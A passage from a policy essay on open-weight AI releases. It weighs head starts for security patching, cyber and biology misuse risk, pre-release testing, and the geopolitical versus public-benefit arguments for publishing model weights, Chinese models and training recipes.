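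Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In Commey's model, a head start succeeds if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year). If adversaries take about 13 months on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95 a year), a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time and a six-month one 60%. Even an unlimited head start succeeds only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds just 11% of the time.

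Deploying patches seems to be the bottleneck. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. Many smaller organizations can't hire on that scale, so they would remain exposed for longer after an open-weight release.

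It is also getting harder to keep a flaw secret while people fix it. In October, researchers using OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that attackers could take over the computer behind an unpatched site. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the problem, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship the fixed software early, wrote that his team independently found one of the flaws the same night they heard that something was coming in PHP.

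InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves less time for patching. OpenAI responded to the PHP case with a five-stage plan for future disclosures. The plan lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). That should help the people writing fixes, but users still have to install them.

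### The argument over an open-weight Mythos

Earlier that autumn, Nathan Lambert had written that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open-weight Mythos to cause more security incidents, but not a different kind of danger.

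The PHP flaws and a series of other critical disclosures, which some people called "Black October", came next. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He still thought some of the original warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

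Lambert's best example is an experiment by Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A model that can find a serious flaw removes one obstacle to an attack, but the attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and then do something profitable or damaging with the files.

But the comparison with GLM-5.3 is weaker than it looks, because by the time Zhipu released GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos for about four months and had found thousands of flaws. An open release of Mythos in April would have given attackers the same tool before defenders had done any of that work. The relative calm after GLM-5.3 could mean that people had overestimated the danger, or that the head start worked.

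The October disclosures don't settle the argument either. Researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model, and a count of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. A count of successful attacks that used open models would be better evidence, but it would be hard to compile because attackers who run the models themselves leave no record with the developer.

### Removing dangerous material from training

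A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a decision that Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new score is still far above the previous model's 33%.

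The removal therefore canceled only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot had good reason to improve, so filtering out the most obviously dangerous material probably can't remove most of the ability. A capable group could also try to train the model on the kind of material that was removed, but that takes data and expertise, so filtering is likely to hinder opportunists more than governments.

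Even a small reduction may be worthwhile if legitimate users lose little. But security teams use the same skills to test their own systems and would lose some help. Filtering may work better in fields where the dangerous knowledge is more specialized and fewer ordinary users need it. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei also cited new research by the company and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

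### Why biology may be different

The July industry letter in favor of open weights argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied in the Anthropic statement that the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

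A head start helps less when the defense is slow to deploy. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, though many owners will install it late. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed. If that took two years on average, and adversaries found substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, even an unlimited head start would succeed only about a third of the time, compared with 72% under the baseline for software.

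Defenders are also easier to identify in biology than in software. Thousands of scattered programmers maintain the world's software, and no lab could find them all in advance. Far fewer organizations develop vaccines or run disease surveillance, so a lab could more easily give them controlled access without releasing the weights. Open weights would still help some biology researchers, but reaching defenders whom a closed program would miss is a weaker reason for release than it is in software.

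There is less public evidence about the attackers. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in lab work. These skills are relevant, but the results don't show that an untrained person could make a dangerous virus. That person would still need materials, equipment and practical ability. Amodei's fear is plausible but unproven, and the possible harm is large enough that a lab shouldn't wait for a successful attack before taking it seriously.

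AISI also estimated that open models overall lag closed ones by four to eight months. If a Chinese lab published an equally dangerous model half a year after an American lab withheld one, the delay would be far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Withholding a biological capability achieves much more if every lab that reaches it also withholds it.

### Testing before release

Amodei and many supporters of open models could agree on testing. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei proposes mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the test results, not an assumption made in advance, to determine whether open models pose a greater risk. He thinks this is close to a consensus, although the White House's August framework is voluntary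 and covers only closed models.

Testing before release matters more for an open model, since the developer can't withdraw it if a later test goes badly. Testers should also assume that some users will modify the model. OpenAI tested for this in 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing the weights, to see how dangerous the model could become.

Testing on the day of release can still underestimate the risk. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let the model run programs and act by itself. People will keep improving that software after the weights are released.

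To determine marginal risk, testers would have to run the same tasks on the model and the best available substitutes, then estimate who would gain from the release. Commey recommends naming each affected group, listing its other routes to the capability, and estimating when defenders could have protection in place. New foreign weights or a sharp fall in the cost of running a model would be reasons to review the decision. The comparison with Kimi might be fairly quick for a model like Ergo, but a frontier model with no open substitute would need a much more thorough assessment, particularly in biology.

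American labs could adopt such tests by themselves, but the marginal risk of their models depends on what Chinese labs publish. A global system would also need to include Mistral and any other developer near the frontier, although China matters most because its open models are the strongest. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that foreign governments can examine a Chinese model before its weights are public. Moonshot offered the model through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and the British and American testers released their findings four days before the weights came out. But the testers could run only a limited set of tests and had no power to delay the release.

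*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States would find it easier to agree on standards with China if it had frontier open models of its own. Both countries would then be accepting comparable limits, and China would have less reason to suspect that the standards were a pretext for crippling its industry. This argument has some merit, but the United States could be credible without publishing a dangerous model if it offered to put its closed models through the same tests.

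The Chinese government would have to be willing to stop or delay a release by one of its own companies for safety reasons, and so far there is little sign that it is. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, was willing to give up some capability to limit misuse when it removed attack material. Amodei thinks cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. An agreement limited to biology would be easier to reach than one on cyberattacks, because the two governments hack each other but neither could expect to keep a pandemic outside its borders.

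## Where the two justifications lead to different decisions

Many supporters of open weights make both the geopolitical and the public-benefit case. This causes little trouble when both cases favor the same release, but they lead to different answers on practical questions such as how much of a training recipe to publish and whether Americans should be free to use Chinese models. They would differ even more if China stopped publishing its best models.

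### The arguments in the July letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 24, 2026, never mentions China, although its title suggests foreign competition. Most of its arguments would hold even if no other country had an AI industry. The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers to lower costs. They also want customers to control their own data and avoid depending on one provider.

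The security argument depends on there being attackers, but it would apply even if they were all American criminals. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. They concede that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Only the argument about national leadership seems to need a rival, because leading means being ahead of other countries. But the signatories mostly measure leadership by how widely Americans use AI at home, in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They mention foreign competition only briefly, for example when they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

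*Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026) develops the argument about customer control. It was written by Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, one of the original signatories. Kostanyan reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs in working products. That concentration would be a risk wherever the providers were based. But Kostanyan also calls domestic open-weight models a matter of economic sovereignty, an argument that does depend on where the models are developed.

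The signatories ask the government to provide computing power to startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and show restraint in regulating open models. They don't ask any company to publish its best model, so OpenAI could sign without promising to release the weights of GPT.

### Who signed and what they sell

Twenty-five organizations initially signed the letter. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the number roughly doubled within a day and reached 77 by the following Tuesday, still without Amazon. By August 3, Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

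| Company | When it signed | What it mainly sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | July 24 | Chips for training and running models |
| Microsoft | July 24 | Software and cloud computing |
| Meta | July 24 | Advertising |
| Replit | July 24 | Programming tools built on other companies' models |
| Google | Weekend of July 25 | Advertising, cloud computing and access to closed models |
| OpenAI | Weekend of July 25 | Access to closed models |
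| Amazon | By August 2 | Retail goods and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Access to closed models |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Revenue predicts the positions of Nvidia and Replit well, but it is a poor predictor for OpenAI, which sells much the same thing as Anthropic. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that banning Chinese models would set "an awful precedent" and welcomed the pressure they put on prices.

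Many signatories have little stake in American leadership as such. They include Siemens and SAP of Germany, Nokia of Finland and Sakana AI of Japan. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, also signed.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't refute them. A chip company can be right that open models lower prices, and Anthropic has an equally obvious interest in disagreeing. Whether Amodei is right to object to the letter's claims about security depends on evidence about attackers and defenders.

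### How advocates use China

Some supporters of open weights object to treating openness as a national allegiance. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls open and closed development "choices made in engineering and distribution". The Open Source Initiative similarly says that a technique published in Beijing can be refined in Boston and tested in Berlin within weeks. If Washington cut American developers off from Chinese models, this exchange would continue without them, and American security researchers would be unable to examine models that everyone else was using.

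Yet both organizations also appeal to competition with China. *Model Panic* warns in its subtitle that fear of open source is "ceding ground to China", and the Open Source Initiative promises that labeling and evaluating open models will strengthen America's position. These claims are compatible, since a government can gain from openness even though no country owns it. Competition with China may also be a more persuasive argument in Washington than cheaper software for hospitals.

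People use China to support opposite policies. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argues that developers shouldn't need federal permission to publish weights, because countries that want their own AI would otherwise build on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used competition with China to justify possible sanctions, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes this as part of a trade argument about dumping, in which a state-backed company sells below cost to damage a foreign industry.

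Dumping worries economists mainly because the seller might raise prices after its competitors have closed. Raising prices is difficult with a model people have already downloaded, since they can keep using it and any host can keep selling access. The Chinese developer would have to wait for its next model to start charging, and by then some American developers might have given up. A supporter of the public-benefit case would object to cheap Chinese models only if this was likely to happen, while someone worried about Chinese influence would object even if the models stayed free forever.

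Appeals to public benefit can also serve political purposes. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes how the Chinese government presents open models as a global public good, a claim that can be true and still serve Beijing's interests.

### National power and the question of whose benefits count

One way to separate the two justifications is to ask which reasons to publish would remain if Chinese models disappeared. Those reasons belong to the public-benefit case, except for the national one that a country may become more powerful when its own people use a technology widely.

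Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He says the advantage goes to the country that most effectively spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, because they raise productivity across the economy. He considers this more important than dominating a new industry and collecting the profits, which is a common explanation for a country's rise. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in several advanced industries, including chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardized parts. A century later, Japan gained a strong position in semiconductors and consumer electronics, while American businesses adopted computers more widely. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary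 engineers.

On this view, an American manufacturer that becomes more productive by using Kimi adds to American power. Chinese strategists seem to take a similar view of their own country. Luong describes a Chinese theory of leadership based on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than one breakthrough model. A Just Security essay also measures American power by innovation and adoption, and expresses doubt that shutting down open-weight development would preserve either.

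Ding's history may be a poor guide if the best AI soon gives its owner a decisive military advantage, as Amodei fears. Electricity took decades to change most factories, and a government with a large lead in AI might not have to wait that long. Even if Ding is right, a company needs people who can use the weights as well as the weights themselves, so money for training engineers might do more for adoption than another release.

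A national argument for diffusion also leaves open whether benefits to foreigners count. Suppose publishing a model would cost American AI companies $12 billion in profits but be worth $10 billion to American users, $5 billion to users in China and $15 billion to users in other countries. If everyone's gains count, the net benefit is $18 billion. If only Americans count, there is a net loss of $2 billion. Someone who cares about America's position relative to China would also subtract the Chinese gain, bringing the loss to $7 billion, though a large enough reduction in Chinese influence elsewhere could offset it.

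The July signatories write about benefits "across our economy". Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, go further and want the American and Chinese governments to treat civilian AI as a global public good. Their view makes the public-benefit case much stronger, because most of the people who could use an American open model live outside the United States.

### Which models to publish and when

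A lab that wanted to reduce Chinese influence would release a model that people who depend on Chinese models would switch to, such as a small competitor to Qwen. A lab interested in public benefit would compare its model with whatever people use now, including expensive American services. It might find that the best choice was a model for medical records, which no Chinese lab had tried to make.

The two justifications conflict most over whether to release a model that is better than any Chinese one, because the release would also help Chinese labs such as Moonshot. Someone who supports openness for its public benefit, and who counts benefits to Chinese users, would treat much of Moonshot's gain as a further benefit, particularly if Moonshot published an improved model in return. Someone whose goal is to counter China would see that gain as a reason against releasing the model.

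The best time to publish also depends on the aim. Suppose an American model would be worth $100 million a month to users until Moonshot publishes an equally good one in five months. Publishing now would give users $500 million of value, while waiting three months would give them $200 million. The delay would be worthwhile for the public if the extra three months of sales financed a later open model worth at least $300 million more to users.

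Someone concerned with China might favor waiting three months because that would reduce Moonshot's possible gain from five months of progress to two. The American model would still come out first, which might be enough to attract startups choosing a model to build their next product on. But a startup that had to choose during those three months could already have settled on Qwen.

Reliability matters as well as timing. The R Street Institute argues that the government showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI when it forced Anthropic's two strongest models offline in June. Downloaded weights avoid that risk, but a company in Jakarta planning several years ahead would also want to know that the releases will continue.

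### Licenses and training recipes

Under either justification, a lab would usually choose a license that lets people use and modify the model freely. A fee for large hosting companies is harder to judge. It would raise some prices, but the public might still gain if the lab spent the money on better models. It could also lead hosts to switch to a free Chinese model. That risk is shrinking because Chinese developers have begun to charge too. Webster notes that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of hosts' revenue when it published Qwen3.8. An American lab could now charge similar fees without giving hosts much reason to leave.

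A license that excluded Chinese users would make sense only as a way to counter China, and it would probably fail, as Meta's prohibition on military use did. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Rules would probably be easier to enforce on chips and large data centers than on a file that thousands of people have copied.

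The two justifications conflict most over training recipes. A recipe saves other labs from repeating experiments, which is a major reason to publish it if the goal is public benefit. Someone trying to limit China's progress would, for the same reason, want to keep it secret or share it only with allied countries.

If a developer published only weights for years and then stopped, users would be left with "artifacts, not capabilities", in the words of Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves*. A country that wants independence from both Washington and Beijing therefore has good reason to ask for the training recipe too, though an American official may think that gives away too much.

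Labs that release models to counter China have one reason to publish some details of how they trained them. A foreign ministry worried about hidden backdoors will find a model easier to trust if the developer documents the training data. The documentation wouldn't prove the model safe, but it could distinguish an American release from a Chinese one without revealing every successful experiment.

### Whether Americans should use Chinese models

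According to Just Security, the restrictions that the administration considered in July were aimed at companies based in China, because it favored open models from American companies. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. The emerging American response combined technical defenses against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for domestic competitors.

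Under the public-benefit justification, a developer's nationality matters only if it makes the model more dangerous or less reliable. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* likewise argues that digital sovereignty depends on who controls the software, not where it came from. A restaurant chain that runs the Chinese model Qwen on its own machines may have more control than one that sends its records to an American service. The risk of a backdoor would more easily justify restricting Chinese models in critical infrastructure than banning them nationwide.

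The geopolitical case gives little support to a general ban on American use of Chinese models. Its main concern is that people in other countries will depend on China, and stopping American businesses from using Qwen would not address that. A ban could deprive Chinese developers of revenue and feedback from American customers. But if Ding is right, it would also weaken the United States by making AI more expensive for American businesses. Shao and Graylin expect a ban to hurt the United States more than China, because foreign competitors would keep using the cheaper models.

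*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. A government could probably stop large American cloud companies from hosting Kimi. Finding private copies would be much harder, and officials would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Even the American models Inkling and Nemotron were trained partly using Chinese models, and a rule broad enough to cover such models would damage the American open models it was supposed to help.

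The harm from a ban would also depend on which models American labs had already released. In July, an American company using Kimi K3 would have had to move to a much weaker open model or pay for a closed one. By December, it could switch to Ergo for coding and lose little. But a ban could give Amazon less reason to keep its prices low, so the public-benefit objection would remain even with good American models available.

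### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor

The leading AI labs have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law so they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that any lab using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of their risks.

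The bargain would serve both goals. A schedule would reassure foreign developers who now rely on Chinese labs for their next upgrade, and competition among hosts would push prices toward the cost of computing. But a lab would accept only if the legal protection was worth more to it than the sales it expected to lose. Congress would also have to keep the protection narrow, because rivals allowed to discuss distillation might also discuss prices.

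The hardest choice would be how far the open versions should trail the labs' best models. An American model released after a six-month delay, about as far behind as Ergo was in December, would win few users from Kimi, although it could help a bank that refuses to use Chinese models. A model released after two months would compete much more strongly but would give Moonshot something new to learn from.

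A law written only to answer China could also lose its purpose quickly. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, Congress might see no reason to keep the schedule, even though users would then have fewer alternatives. Supporters who care about prices and customer control should want those aims in the law as well.

### Four changes of fact

Changing the facts makes the differences clearer. The table assumes that everything else stays the same and compares the reasons for another American release.

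| Change | Geopolitical case | Public-benefit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese labs stop publishing their best models | Usually weaker, unless users move to Chinese online services | Stronger, because users lose a source of free upgrades |
| American open models take the lead | Weaker once the lead is large enough to keep users | Still strong if the new model improves on existing ones |
| The two governments reach an accord | Weaker if the accord makes dependence on China less dangerous | Mostly unchanged, with more chance to share recipes |
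| Testing finds a serious hazard | Withhold, unless China already offers an equivalent | Withhold, unless the benefits exceed the added harm to everyone |

### If China closes its best models

China's government has considered closing its models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts a Reuters report from early July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release. The draft export controls followed in October. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 40 technologies in the full proposal, which would ban the export of 14 and require a license for the other 26.

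Some categories in China's draft export controls could be hard to apply to a general model. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A model that is good at programming can usually do some of both. Officials could therefore block many releases or allow nearly all of them, depending on how strictly they read the rules. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly distinguishes between cutting off the supply of open models now and showing that Beijing can do so.

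Beijing hasn't banned open-weight releases, and Webster doubts that officials fear what dissidents could do with the models, because the state already controls China's online platforms closely. A cyberattack or a demonstration that AI could help create a pathogen seems more likely to change their minds. Even then, they could require safer training instead of prohibiting publication. Chinese labs also trail American ones, so officials may expect to see a new danger in the United States first and have time to react.

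Openness benefits China in the meantime. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* says developers around the world help improve the models, which partly offsets China's shortage of chips. Open models may also help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the political advantages of openness make a complete retreat from it unlikely, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

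Companies may close models for their own commercial reasons. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* doubted that the state would spend the billions needed to sustain this work. In mid-November, Alibaba changed its policy again and launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Webster thinks commercial motives best explain Alibaba's earlier decision to keep the strongest Qwen3.6 model closed, since the company has its own cloud business and can serve customers directly.

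Partial closure therefore seems more likely than complete closure. Large cloud companies might keep their best models private while startups such as Moonshot continue to publish theirs. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Alibaba's launch, so the two policies already coexist.

If the closure became general, users would have to look elsewhere for improvements. Another American release would be more useful, because it would no longer compete with a new Kimi. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary by Vivek Chilukuri, connects the draft controls to AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it uses. Singapore, which based its national model on Qwen3, might need a new base. A model with a complete training recipe would better protect the country against another supplier changing its mind.

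The geopolitical effect is less certain. If there were no new Chinese weights to download, many foreign users might choose an American or European service, so an American open release would win fewer users away from China. But those who moved to Chinese online services would be more exposed than they were when using downloaded weights. The geopolitical reason for release would therefore be stronger for each of those users, though it would apply to fewer people.

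Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, sees a Chinese retreat as an opportunity to spread American technology. This changes the goal from preventing Chinese influence to gaining American influence. Llama's history gives little reason to expect much influence from foreign downloads alone. A better argument for acting, from the R Street Institute, is that an American open model could become the only option that neither government controls. That would benefit users even if it gave Washington no influence over them.

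### If American models lead or the governments agree

If American labs produced the best open models and users adopted them, as Brookings expects, the labs would have achieved much of the geopolitical aim. They would still need to release new models occasionally to avoid a decline like Llama's, but a lead of a few weeks might be enough. Releasing a model six months ahead of China's would win some extra users but give Chinese labs far more to copy.

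The public-benefit case for open weights would still hold even if every user already preferred American models, because a better model could lower costs or do work that no earlier one could. It would weaken only if improvements became small, a good closed service became nearly as cheap and useful, or losing profits from the model prevented more valuable research.

The effect of an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would depend mainly on its terms. Shao and Graylin hoped that the talks opened by the May summit between Trump and Xi would lead to common safety guidelines, tests and eventually lasting institutions. An agreement limited to terrorism and criminal misuse would not reduce worries about espionage and dependence. One that gave foreign inspectors access to Chinese models might, though the inspectors couldn't prove that a model had no backdoor.

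Cheaper models would be just as useful after an accord between the United States and China as before it. The largest additional benefit might come from training recipes, because labs in both countries could share more of their expensive experiments if their governments no longer treated every exchange as a strategic loss. Companies would still keep some work secret for commercial reasons.

### If testing finds a serious hazard

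Supporters of either justification should want a lab to withhold a model that could help create a pandemic virus, if no comparable model is already available. Publishing it would endanger the public and arm America's adversaries.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that the reasons for government review of closed models also apply to open ones. Such a review can be useful even though users can remove the safeguards, as long as testers also examine the model without them.

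Frank replies that foreign open models will remain available even if Washington restricts American ones. But an American lab that releases a dangerous model because it expects China to publish an equally dangerous one next year is still responsible for any harm its model causes in the meantime.

The two justifications could still lead to different decisions about less catastrophic hazards. Suppose a model is unusually good at running financial scams in Indonesian. Its release would do little harm to American security, so a lab trying to win Indonesian users from Qwen might be tempted to release it anyway. A lab seeking public benefit would count the victims' losses as much as other users' gains. It might instead release a smaller model that can't run the scams and give banks controlled access to the stronger one so they can learn to detect such scams.
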